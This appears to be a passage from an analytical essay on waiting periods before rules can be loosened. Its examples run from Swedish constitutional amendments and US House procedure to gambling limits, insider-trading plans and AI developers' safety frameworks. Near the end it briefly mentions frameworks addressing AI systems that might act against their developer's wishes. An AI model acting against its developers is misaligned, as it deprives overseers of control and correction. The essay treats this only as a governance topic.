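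A third of the Riksdag's members, 117 of 349, can also call a binding referendum on a pending amendment, held on election day. In October 2025 a request for one received only 70 votes, the Riksdag reported.

A recent amendment to Sweden's constitution allows parliament to pass laws that revoke the Swedish citizenship of dual nationals who obtained it by fraud or committed certain serious crimes. The Riksdag approved the amendment in May 2026, and after the election on 13 September the new Riksdag approved it again on 11 November by 292 votes to 51, according to UA.News' *Swedish parliament approves constitutional change on dual nationals' citizenship*, which relays a report by The Local.

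The timing suggests that the six-month wait did not produce this large majority. In January, four months before the first vote, the Social Democrats dropped their opposition to the change, UA.News reported. They cited the need to fight gang crime.

The coming election may still have mattered, because it gave the government a reason to seek support beyond its own side. If all 349 members vote, an amendment needs 175 votes to pass, so a coalition of 176 could lose only one seat at the election and still pass it, while a group of parties with 292 could lose 117. The September election produced no clear winner, and the government stayed on only as a caretaker, so an amendment that relied on a narrow majority in May might have failed in November. A second-vote rule can therefore encourage compromise before the first vote, even if no one changes their mind during the wait.

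Freezing the text makes flaws in it harder to correct. Critics said that the amendment did not make clear which crimes could lead to the loss of citizenship, and a Social Democratic member worried that it might cover accounting offences or forgetting a secret document at a conference hotel. The Centre Party also disliked the wording. By November, changing it would have meant starting again and waiting for another election. The next government will have to settle the list of crimes in an ordinary law, which needs only one vote.

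Sweden may soon make its constitution even harder to amend. *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende*, a Riksdag committee report, supports a change that would require the votes of at least half of all members (175) the first time and two thirds (233) the second. The Riksdag has adopted the proposal, which needs a second vote after the 2026 election. The Social Democrats note that Swedish parties already seek two-thirds majorities in practice.

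The Netherlands already has a similar rule, and in May 1999 a second vote there stopped an amendment to allow binding referendums on new laws. The proposal won a clear majority in the Dutch senate, which would have been enough at the first vote, but it fell one vote short of the two thirds required at the second. When a rule combines a delay with a higher threshold, it is hard to tell later which of them caused the result.

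### Letting one chamber delay another

Britain's Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 let the unelected House of Lords delay most bills but not defeat them. If the elected House of Commons passes the same bill in two successive sessions, and at least a year separates the bill's second reading in the first session from its final Commons vote in the next, it can become law without the Lords' agreement. For bills that deal only with taxes and spending, the Lords can cause a delay of only one month. They keep a full veto over any bill to extend a parliament beyond five years, so a Commons majority cannot postpone an election past that limit without their consent.

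The Commons cannot vote to skip the year, but it can change the rule. Under the 1911 act the wait was two years, spread over three sessions. In 1947 the Labour government proposed to halve it, and the Lords refused. The Commons then used the 1911 procedure to pass the change over their objections, and the government called an extra session of a few weeks in 1948 to reach the required three. The majority still had to wait the full two years, so the shorter wait became law only in December 1949.

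Between 1911 and 2004, only seven bills became law in this way. As with the low cancellation rates for doorstep sales, this could mean that the power to delay rarely matters, or that the two sides usually compromise to avoid the wait.

The bill to give Ireland its own parliament shows how a delay can change an outcome without changing anyone's mind. The Commons first passed it in January 1913, but the Lords rejected it. Its supporters kept their majority throughout, but it became law only in September 1914, after the First World War had begun. Parliament suspended the act at once, and it never took effect.

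Under the US Senate's filibuster, 41 of the 100 senators can usually prevent a vote on a bill, because ending debate takes 60 votes. Magliocca (2013), in *Don't Be So Impatient*, wants to restore the filibuster to something closer to its original form, so that it delays bills rather than defeats them. Opponents of a bill once had to keep talking, and he thinks filibusters became too easy when that requirement ended. *The Filibuster* (2010) argues that the modern filibuster is unconstitutional, but accepts that all procedure delays the majority to some extent and treats how much delay is acceptable as a matter of degree.

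Even with the 60 votes needed to end debate, a Senate majority can lose a lot of time. In 2009 the Senate had to stay in session for more than a month to pass President Obama's health-care law, according to *Limited Obstruction*, a political science paper. The Democrats had 60 votes, but compulsory gaps between votes and the Republicans' other delaying tactics held them up. The bill passed on 24 December, and less than four weeks later the Democrats lost their sixtieth vote when a Republican won a special election in Massachusetts. The House then had to accept the Senate's version, and Congress made what changes it could in a separate budget bill that needed only a simple majority. With another month before the election, the two chambers might have agreed on a different law.

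Obstruction also uses up the chamber's time. Suppose a majority has 100 days of debate, and a bill takes two days without obstruction and ten days with it. Obstruction then cuts the number of bills the majority can pass from fifty to ten, so it has to give up the forty it cares about least. A rule that only requires a bill to be public for three days uses far less of the chamber's time, because the chamber can debate other things in the meantime.

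### The 72-hour rules

The US House of Representatives generally can't take up a bill until its text, or the committee's report on it, has been public for 72 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Legislative Measures in the House of Representatives (The "72-Hour Rule")* (2025). Until 2019 the rule required three days, and the House counted parts of days, so a bill published on Monday evening could reach the floor on Wednesday morning. The 72-hour requirement prevents this, but weekends now always count toward the waiting period.

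The House can still alter the text without restarting the clock. Its Rules Committee writes a "special rule" for most major bills, a resolution that sets the terms of debate. Adopting the resolution can also immediately insert new wording into the bill. The current Republican leaders have promised to publish major amendments of this kind in advance, but they count the notice period the old way, from Monday night to Wednesday morning.

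A simple majority can also waive the 72 hours. Suppose leaders finish writing a bill on Tuesday night and want to pass it on Wednesday. A special rule, which sets the terms of debate, normally has to wait one legislative day unless two thirds of those voting agree to take it up sooner. So on Tuesday the Rules Committee reports a resolution that removes this wait. On Wednesday the House adopts that resolution, then adopts a special rule that waives the 72 hours, and then passes the bill. Each step takes only a simple majority, so the two-thirds requirement does little to slow the majority down.

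Leaders can shorten even the overnight wait by ending a legislative day early. At 1:23 a.m. on 23 June 2016, the Rules Committee presented a special rule for a military construction and veterans' funding bill. The legislative day was still 22 June because the House had not adjourned. The House adjourned at 1:34, met again at 2:30 and took up the special rule at 2:33, so the one-day wait lasted seventy minutes.

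There are few counts of how often the House skips its waits. An old paper by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reported that 11 of 26 appropriations bills had passed the House under waivers of the three-day wait. Congress then normally passed thirteen such bills a year, so the 26 probably cover two years. According to the paper, copies of bills also often became available only a day or more after their official filing. The official *Deschler-Brown Precedents*, published by the GPO, notes that the House "often waived" the three-day wait for conference reports, the compromise texts agreed between the two chambers. The House Rules Committee's *Reference List of Rule and Budget Act Waivers* includes the three-day wait among the rules that the committee waives.

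Waivers are especially common at the end of a session. The standing rules lift some waits in the last few days, but the House rarely fixes its closing date in advance, so nobody knows when the last few days begin. Leaders therefore pass special rules to get the same effect, and their opponents call this "martial law". The Congressional Research Service gives fifteen examples of members using the phrase between 1991 and 2014, under majorities of both parties. Supporters say the waivers only do what the standing rules were meant to do. But members are also most likely to pass a bill unread when leaders have to finish it by Christmas.

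In 2016 California voters approved Proposition 54, which put a 72-hour rule into the state constitution. A house of the legislature can waive the rule for a bill only if the governor states in writing that a declared emergency makes this necessary, and two thirds of all the house's members then agree in a separate recorded vote. Legislators can't repeal the rule on their own, because constitutional amendments need the voters' approval.

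In even-numbered years, most bills have to pass by 31 August, so their final text must be online by 28 August. Legislators may do their last-minute bargaining three days earlier. But reporters, opponents and members who weren't involved then have three days to read the result, and if they find a mistake, correcting it starts another 72-hour wait.

### Whether a delay that a majority can waive does any good

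A sceptic could say that if a hasty majority can waive a delay, the delay only makes the waiver visible. *Congressional Procedure* describes a common assumption among political scientists that a determined majority can change any of a legislature's procedures. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule discusses a principle that follows from such a view: if a dominant majority will get its way whatever the rules, the rules should let it do so with as little time and effort as possible. On this principle, the two special rules on that Wednesday were a waste of time.

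But leaders are often in more of a hurry than their members. Suppose 225 of the House's 435 members support a bill, and ten of them want two more days to read it. Without a publication rule, those ten have to vote for the bill now or vote against something they support. With the rule, leaders need 218 votes for a waiver. If everyone votes and the bill's opponents refuse, they get only 215. The ten have kept the wait without opposing the bill. In general, if S members support the bill and w of them want more time, the wait survives when

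w > S − 218

A waivable delay is strongest against a narrow majority. Eight reluctant members are enough to block a waiver when S is 225, but it takes 83 when S is 300.

This assumes that members vote on the waiver according to whether they want more time. In the House they usually vote with their party on procedure, and defeats are rare. In June 2023, eleven Republicans joined the Democrats to vote down a special rule, the first such defeat since 2002. They were angry about a debt-limit deal, not the speed of the bills. Still, the episode shows that a separate procedural vote gives a small group of members some power if they are willing to use it.

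The US Constitution lets one-fifth of the members present demand a recorded vote, so a majority can't hide who voted for a special rule. But the same rule may waive the 72-hour wait, limit amendments and set the length of debate, so a vote for it reveals little about who wanted to skip the wait. California avoids this problem by holding a separate vote on the waiver.

For visibility to restrain the majority, waiving the delay must also hurt it politically. Elster argues that politicians who make a principled argument in one setting have to stand by it later, even when it hurts them. If that constraint were strong, a party that had protested against "martial law" in opposition would find it hard to use the same waivers once in power. The fifteen examples suggest that the constraint is weak, at least for a procedure that few voters follow.

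The sceptic is right when every member of the majority is in a hurry, and the wait can then shrink to seventy minutes. But a body of 435 members will often include ten who want to read the bill first, while a company board of seven, all worried about the same rival's launch, may have no one who wants to wait.

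## Setting the length, the direction and the exceptions

Whoever sets a delay has to decide who may waive it, which changes it applies to, how long it lasts, and how to stop people from rushing to act before it starts.

### Delaying one direction only

British gambling companies must let customers limit how much they pay into their accounts. A customer can lower her limit immediately. To raise it, she has to ask, wait at least 24 hours and then confirm the change. If she does nothing, the lower limit stays. The Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* sets out the current wording, in force since 30 September 2026. Companies once had only to "take all reasonable steps" to make customers wait, but the law firm Bird & Bird notes that this is now an absolute obligation. The Commission also made immediate reductions a requirement,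 where before they were only guidance.

The wait suits a customer who has just lost money and wants to win it back. If that urge lasts six hours on average, the fading formula gives a 98 percent chance that it will end within a day. If it lasts three days on average, the chance is only 28 percent. Present bias can still sway her when she confirms, because her limit can rise immediately. A stricter version would raise it a day after she confirms. She could still open an account with another company, since the rule only requires a limit on each account.

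Delaying increases in a limit but not reductions makes sense when being too loose for a few days does more harm than being too strict. Suppose engineers find a crack in a factory boiler and want to lower its maximum pressure. If the boiler has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding each day and an explosion would cost £50 million, waiting seven days to lower the limit has an expected cost of £350,000. If the lower limit costs £2,000 a day in lost output, waiting seven days to raise it costs £14,000. People also tend to push for bad decisions in one direction, since managers who are behind on orders rarely demand a lower limit. Both points apply to most safety rules. An AI developer, for example, could add a release criterion at once but wait before dropping one.

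Whoever writes the rule then has to define loosening. A customer with a daily limit of £10 and a weekly limit of £100 can pay in at most £70 a week. If she removes the daily limit, she can pay in £30 more, even though her weekly limit hasn't changed. Changing what a limit measures can also loosen it. Under a gross limit of £100 a week, someone who pays in £100 and withdraws it all has to wait until the next week to pay in more. Under a net limit, which subtracts withdrawals, he can pay in another £100 at once. Since September, British companies have been allowed to use the name "deposit limit" only for gross limits. A workable test is that a change loosens a rule if it allows anything the rule previously prevented.

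A long wait before loosening a limit can also discourage people from setting a strict one. A gambler who can undo a £20 limit in a day risks little by trying it, but if she had to wait three months, she might set £200 or no limit at all. A company board could likewise hesitate to adopt a cautious new rule if loosening it later would take a long time.

### How long to wait

The cost of waiting limits how long a delay should be. Suppose a share p of people are about to make a mistake that costs H, the mood behind it lasts T days on average, and each day of waiting costs everyone c. With a wait of D days, the average loss per person is

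p·H·exp(−D/T) + c·D

The first part shrinks as the wait gets longer and the second part grows. The total is smallest when

D = T·ln(p·H / (c·T))

If p·H is less than c·T, no wait is worth its cost. The table gives the best wait when 5 percent of people are making a mistake and each day of waiting costs $5.

| Cost of a mistake | Mood lasts 2 days on average | Mood lasts 20 days on average |
|---|---|---|
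| $1,000 | 3.2 days | No wait |
| $10,000 | 7.8 days | 32 days |

For the two-day mood, making the mistake ten times as harmful lengthens the best waiting period by less than five days. A legislator who doubles a waiting period because the harm is severe may therefore add more burden than protection.

Some delays are meant to last until secret information becomes public, rather than until a mood passes. Company directors and officers often learn important news before investors do, and American law forbids them to trade on it. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, adopted Rule 10b5-1 to let them sell shares without constant legal risk. If an insider writes a trading plan while she knows nothing important that the public doesn't, the planned trades are protected whatever she learns later. At first the rule did not require any wait between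 adopting a plan and trading. Someone who knew that bad results were coming could adopt a plan, sell the same day and cite the plan as a defence, even though the sale was illegal.

*Gaming the System*, a January 2021 study by Larcker, Quinn and Tayan, examined 20,595 of these plans at 2,140 companies. For each plan, it compared the company's share price with its industry over the six months after the first sale. A fall means the insider avoided a loss by selling.

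| Time from adopting the plan to the first sale | Later return compared with the industry |
|---|---|
| Under 30 days | −2.5% |
| 30 to 60 days | −1.5% |
| Over 60 days | No sign of avoided losses |

About 39 percent of the plans started trading within 60 days. Insiders who sold before the company's next quarterly results avoided a fall of 2 to 3 percent, while those who sold afterwards avoided none.

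Larcker and colleagues recommended a wait of four to six months. Their overall figures would support a wait closer to two months, but the executives they studied chose their own waits. Those with bad news to exploit may have chosen short ones, so it is unclear how long a compulsory wait has to be to stop them. Executives with plans for a single sale avoided losses even when the wait was long, and Larcker and colleagues wanted the SEC to ban such plans.

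In December 2022 the SEC added a compulsory wait. The most common voluntary wait was 30 days and the SEC had proposed 120, according to Hunton's *SEC Unanimously Approves New 10b5-1 Plan Conditions and Expands Required Disclosures*. It settled on a formula for directors and officers, which is in the eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, the government's online text of the rule. Let R be the number of days from adopting the plan until two business days after the company files its results for that quarter. The wait in days is then

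W = min(120, max(90, R))

Other insiders wait 30 days, and a company trading in its own shares doesn't have to wait. Suppose a company files its annual results on 25 February 2026 and its first-quarter results on 5 May.

| Plan adopted | 90 days end | Two business days after results | 120 days end | Wait ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | 30 December | 27 February | 29 January | 29 January |
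| 2 February 2026 | 3 May | 7 May | 2 June | 7 May |
| 20 March 2026 | 18 June | 7 May | 18 July | 18 June |

In the first case, the 120-day cap lets the insider sell four weeks before the annual results. This probably does little harm, because on 1 October she knew little about a quarter that had just begun, and the company published the previous quarter's results in the autumn. The cap also prevents late accounts from delaying her sale indefinitely.

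The cap would matter more if companies reported less often. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting them publish results twice a year instead of quarterly. It warned in the proposal that this could raise questions about how long to pause insiders' trades, according to Bloomberg Government's *Insider Trading Anxiety Muddles SEC’s Semiannual Reporting Push* (2026). Suppose a director knows on 1 April that the first quarter went badly and adopts a plan that day. With quarterly reports, investors learn the news in May, long before she can sell. With half-yearly reports in August and the same cap, she could sell on 30 July, before investors learn the news.

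### Trading since the wait began

Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025), in *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*, analysed 174,634 sales by directors and officers from 2021 to 2024. Among plan sales whose filings gave the plan's adoption date, the share made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1 percent to 1.7 percent, and many insiders now sell between 90 and 120 days after adoption.

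Insiders also seem to profit less from inside information. Over the 30 days after a plan sale, share prices did 1.9 percentage points better relative to the market than they had before the reform, compared with an improvement of 0.8 points for sales outside plans. Insiders became 3.4 percentage points less likely to make a plan sale shortly before disappointing results. The market fell for much of 2022 and rose after the reform, which could distort these comparisons, but the findings for plan sales held up when Kim and colleagues measured returns in other ways.

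The wait may not explain all of the improvement. Honigsberg and Jackson (2026), in *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, point out that law firms had been urging companies to tighten their own insider-trading policies since 2020. Kim and colleagues found the largest improvement at companies whose insiders had often sold early, but this fits either explanation, because those companies had the most to change. The timing of the sales is easier to attribute to the wait, because the share of early sales stayed at around 30 percent until the rule took effect and then dropped almost to zero. Gradual changes in company policy are unlikely to have caused such a sudden drop, but they could explain part of the improvement in returns.

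The reform also seemed to make share prices reflect information slightly less efficiently at the companies it affected most, perhaps because investors had been learning something from insiders' sales.

### Exceptions and ways around a delay

The American Bar Association had warned the SEC that a longer wait would push insiders into selling outside plans. Plans' share of all insider sales fell only from 52.5 to 50.3 percent, although Kim and colleagues think the true fall was somewhat larger because some insiders had not reported earlier plan sales as such. Insiders who used to sell soon after adopting a plan made far fewer plan sales but about as many other sales as before, so they don't seem to have moved their trades outside plans. Their sales outside plans still showed signs of inside information.

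An insider can also cancel a plan at any time, without waiting. An insider who knows that good news is coming gains by cancelling a sale and keeping her shares, even though cancelling looks like the cautious choice. Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023) found in *When and How Are Rule 10b5-1 Plans Used for Insider Stock Sales?* that chief executives appeared to profit from cancelling plans selectively. Kim and colleagues found that share prices tended to rise after the cancellations that companies have had to disclose since the reform. The law firm Wilson Sonsini had told the SEC that some officers cancel to avoid seeming to profit from good news, but those officers would be cancelling after the price had already risen.

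Under SEC guidance, an insider who cancels even one planned trade ends the whole plan and loses its protection for later trades unless she adopts a new one. A director or officer who adopts a new plan must wait at least another 90 days. This discourages cancelling, but cancelling is still worthwhile for someone who expects the price to jump next week. Before leaving one direction free of delay, a rule-maker should ask who could profit from the exemption.

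Emergencies are the usual reason for letting people skip a wait. Some groups keep shared money in computer programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. Members vote with tokens, and the program automatically carries out proposals that pass. It may wait several days before doing so, to let members who object withdraw their money. But a programming error may need a quick repair, so the group may want a faster procedure.

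Suppose members vote with tokens on how to spend a shared fund. An ordinary proposal needs half the votes and takes effect after seven days, while an emergency proposal needs two thirds and takes effect after one. Someone who gets hold of two thirds of the tokens for a day, perhaps by borrowing them, can pay herself the whole fund before the other members react. Her two-thirds majority is no evidence of an emergency. California's waiver rule requires a declared emergency as well as a two-thirds vote.

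A safer emergency route would allow members only to freeze payments. They could freeze them immediately, publish the repair and let it take effect after the full seven days. The freeze would lock honest members out of their money for a week, and an attacker could trigger it to cause trouble, but she couldn't use it to take the fund. Any safety rule can handle emergencies the same way, with a fast route for stopping and a slow one for starting again, unless stopping is itself dangerous, as it would be for a hospital's power supply.

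### The rush before a delay starts

Many stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a set amount, to give investors time to calm down and gather information. But investors can see when prices are nearing the threshold. If selling now costs an investor 1 percent of the value of her shares, and being unable to sell during a halt would cost her 4 percent, she sells once she thinks the chance of a halt is above one in four. Her sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which makes a halt more likely and gives the next investor a reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

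In January 2016 China introduced a halt rule for its stock markets and dropped it within days. The episode fits the magnet effect, in which an approaching halt speeds up selling, but prices might have fallen as fast without the rule. Even a fall that speeds up near the threshold is weak evidence, because steep falls are more likely to reach it. A better test would be to compare similar falls under different thresholds and see whether selling speeds up at 4 percent when the halt comes at 5 but not when it comes at 10. The prospect of a halt can also slow selling, since investors who trust it to bring back buyers have less reason to panic.

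The SEC's reform is a different kind of test, because insiders had about twenty months' warning. The SEC's chair said in June 2021 that he was considering a compulsory wait, and it took effect in February 2023. Insiders who adopted plans before then could still sell early. In the summer of 2021, the share of insider sales made under plans rose to 61 percent, but only because other sales fell. Kim and colleagues found no increase in sales soon after adoption. An insider who wants to cheat needs bad news to exploit, which she can't produce on demand. Gun buyers and divorcing couples can bring their plans forward more easily, so this finding gives little reassurance to anyone writing a rule for them.

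People can also prepare for a delay by asking for more than they need. A gambler who knows that raising her limit will take a day may set it at £500 when she opens the account, though she means to spend £50. An insider can keep a trading plan running at all times and cancel it whenever good news is due. Rule-makers can prevent the race to a threshold by making a delay permanent, but this gives people more reason to collect permissions in advance. An expiry date on unused permissions would help limit such stockpiling.

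### A checklist

The author of a delay should be able to answer these questions before it takes effect:

- **Who starts the clock?** The person who wants the change should start it by stating exactly what the change is. Otherwise people will file vague requests early and fill in the details once the wait is over.
- **What resets it?** Any change that loosens the proposal should restart the wait. Under the SEC's rule, changing the amount, price or timing of a trade restarts it, while switching brokers on identical terms doesn't.
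- **Who may waive it?** This should be someone who gains nothing from the shortcut and who has to give a reason that others can check. If nobody can waive the delay, the rule needs a way to stop something dangerous at once.
- **Is a waiver published?** People can object in time only if they hear about the waiver before the decision takes effect. American companies disclose cancelled trading plans in their next quarterly or annual report, and Kim and colleagues suggest that faster disclosure might deter more of the abuse.
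- **Does silence mean yes or no?** Silence should leave the stricter rule in place. A British gambler who forgets to confirm keeps her lower limit, whereas an American insider's planned sale goes ahead unless she cancels it.

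## What AI developers' rules say about overriding release criteria

By December 2025, twelve AI developers had published safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the frameworks contained conditions for halting a release, and all twelve described how the company would update the document. METR's list of nine elements that the frameworks tend to share does not include a minimum wait before an override.

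### Who decides

The table sets Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) beside OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy | The company's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision |
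| Can a rival's conduct be a reason? | Yes, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve | Yes, if the rival has released a high-risk system without similar safeguards |
| Who can loosen the criteria | The board, after consulting the trust | The leadership, on the same group's advice |
| When the public hears | By the day a new policy takes effect; changes to safeguards usually appear in the next risk report | OpenAI promises to announce any loosening that it bases on a rival's conduct |
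| Minimum wait | None | None |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body that Anthropic set up to hold it to its public mission. OpenAI's column may soon be out of date, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and then tell the board and the trust. Outside experts must review it only if the trust asks, or if the report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments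 could arrive 37 days after the board received the report, and Anthropic does not have to delay the model's release until then. The company hopes that outside reviews will in future finish before the board's review, and says it may make that a requirement. Delaying release until the outside review is finished would give the people making the decision new information.

### When a rival goes first

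OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025. According to the press report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), the change reflected growing pressure on developers to release models quickly. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required the company to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions, and it could do so in an afternoon.

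Anthropic handles the same pressure by requiring both the board and the trust to approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous. If Anthropic uses this argument when it judges that the industry's models pose a high risk, it must also publish what it knows about competitors and what it has done to warn the public. These requirements make the argument harder to use but don't impose a delay.

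Anthropic also promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has built or is about to build a model that can largely automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no rival will soon do the same. In the second, it has strong evidence that every company with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that its safeguards work. Neither promise applies if even one careless rival is level with Anthropic. Managers would probably feel the most pressure to override a criterion in a race against such a rival, and the policy leaves that decision to them.

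### Loosening that is hard to see

A rival's release can also weaken a criterion without anyone proposing an override, depending on what the developer compares its model with. The table uses Anthropic's July 2026 text and METR's December 2025 descriptions of the other four.

| Framework | Conditions for halting a release | Conditions for halting development | What the developer compares the model with |
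|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two scenarios that depend on rivals | The same two | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | A world without generative AI |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Whether the model "uniquely" enables an attack |
| xAI | Yes | No | Mostly scores on set tests |

The comparisons for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from their criteria on chemical and biological weapons. The choice of comparison can determine whether a model may be released. Suppose a novice has a 1 percent chance of succeeding at a dangerous task with 2021 tools, a 5 percent chance with a rival's newest model, and a 6 percent chance with the model a developer wants to release. The new model adds five percentage points over the 2021 tools but only one over the rival's model. If the developer's criterion allows an increase of two points,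 it blocks the release under the first comparison and permits it under the second.

A fixed baseline is therefore a modest form of self-binding, because a careless rival can't change it. Meta's wording looks more exposed to what rivals release, because once a rival's model can help with the same attack, it is harder to say that Meta's model uniquely enables it.

Vague criteria cause a different problem, because the people applying them can decide that they have been met. Anthropic used to define levels of safeguards with specific lists of controls. It found the lists too rigid for future models, and its recommendations now call for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. The change is reasonable given the uncertainty about which safeguards future models will need. But if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer find an argument strong, they have not overridden anything, so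 a rule that delays overrides would not apply, even if most outside experts would find the argument weak.

Developers can also change how they define their criteria. Anthropic considers its threshold for automating AI research crossed if, among other things, AI capabilities progress at twice the earlier rate and automation plausibly explains much of the change. In July 2026 it clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it were dramatically faster than progress without AI tools. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If METR was comparing this with progress without AI tools, its finding alone doesn't show that the threshold was crossed.

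It is unclear whether the July change loosened the rule. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, and that this is hard to define precisely. The earlier wording also compared progress with the past. The test suggested for gambling limits is whether a change allows anything the rule previously prevented, which has no clear answer when people disagree about what the rule prevented.

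### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the policy's central promise as pausing development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

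Anthropic changed the details around its pledge before it changed the pledge itself. In October 2024 it extended the interval between its full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also stopped requiring a fixed safety margin between a model's abilities and the danger threshold, because it didn't think the science of testing could support one. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the set of attackers that its stricter security standard had to withstand. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders.

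Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The company said it made the change because the dangers in question involved large numbers of people using unguarded models, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft by an employee. That may well be correct, but when a company changes a criterion shortly before a launch, outsiders can't easily tell whether it found a mistake in the criterion or couldn't meet it.

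On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced the pledge. The new policy separates what the company expects to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to taking the industry-wide measures on its own. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

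Anthropic argues more fully in the policy itself that the danger to society depends on all developers together. In its view, if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the others. The pause could then leave the world less safe.

This argument depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by pausing compared with the danger the pause would remove. If its next model were very dangerous, holding it back would remove a large risk whatever other developers did. If the model were only slightly more dangerous than those already on sale, a pause would achieve little and might lose Anthropic a lot of influence. The old pledge required a pause in both cases. The new policy lets Anthropic weigh the lost influence against the danger, but Anthropic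 gains financially if it decides not to pause, and it has published no figures that would let anyone else check its decision.

Some of Anthropic's own reasoning also supports critics of the change. The company says one success of its earlier policy was its "forcing function", the pressure that a public commitment put on staff to get safety work done. It hopes published safety goals will have the same effect, but it describes them as "not hard commitments" and says only that it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it has failed to reach it.

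The timing of the change counts partly in Anthropic's favour. The company said it did not yet face the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while less careful rivals carried on. It was therefore changing the rule before the pressure was greatest, just as Ulysses made his plans before he heard the Sirens. But a pledge to pause is meant for a time when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge once such a time looked likely.

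Four more versions followed in the next 134 days. Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by letting the trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 tightened the policy by making Anthropic disclose when it removes material from a public report, but loosened it by cutting the guaranteed readership of the complete reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic published both changes in one document with one effective date, so a rule that delayed only loosening would have required splitting them.

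### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore loosen a criterion on 1 March, release a model under the new wording on 2 March, and wait until 31 March to publish the change and its reasons. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but the 2 March release would comply with the framework as amended.

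The European Union's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, works in a similar way. Signatories define their own tiers of risk. They must send any framework update to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it, with a record of what changed and why. The AI Office can ask questions, but signatories don't have to wait for them.

These duties may not cover the documents that contain the companies' best-known promises. Anthropic meets laws such as SB 53 through separate compliance documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian law and the European code, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices, some of which go beyond legal requirements. A company that loosens a promise found only in its voluntary policy may have no legal duty to explain the change to the public. The separation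 has a sensible purpose, because companies would probably make fewer ambitious promises if each one exposed them to fines.

### Whether anyone can say no

A delay lets other people influence a decision only if someone can object, and few frameworks give anyone that role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

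The gap between best and typical practice was widest for governance, where the scores were 75 and 20 percent. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. xAI's framework, for example, covers procedures that the company "may utilize".

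The scores cover written promises rather than behaviour, and they involve a good deal of judgment. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, where companies are still working out what to measure. They scored an Anthropic policy that predates version 3.0, so Anthropic's lead may have changed since. Vague documents are still a problem for a delay, because outsiders who can't tell whether a company has broken its rule can't tell whether the wait should have started.

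The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related complaint about the 2025 version. It calls the structure clearer than before and welcomes the attention to AI systems that might act against their developer's wishes inside the company. But it argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

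### Hurried tests

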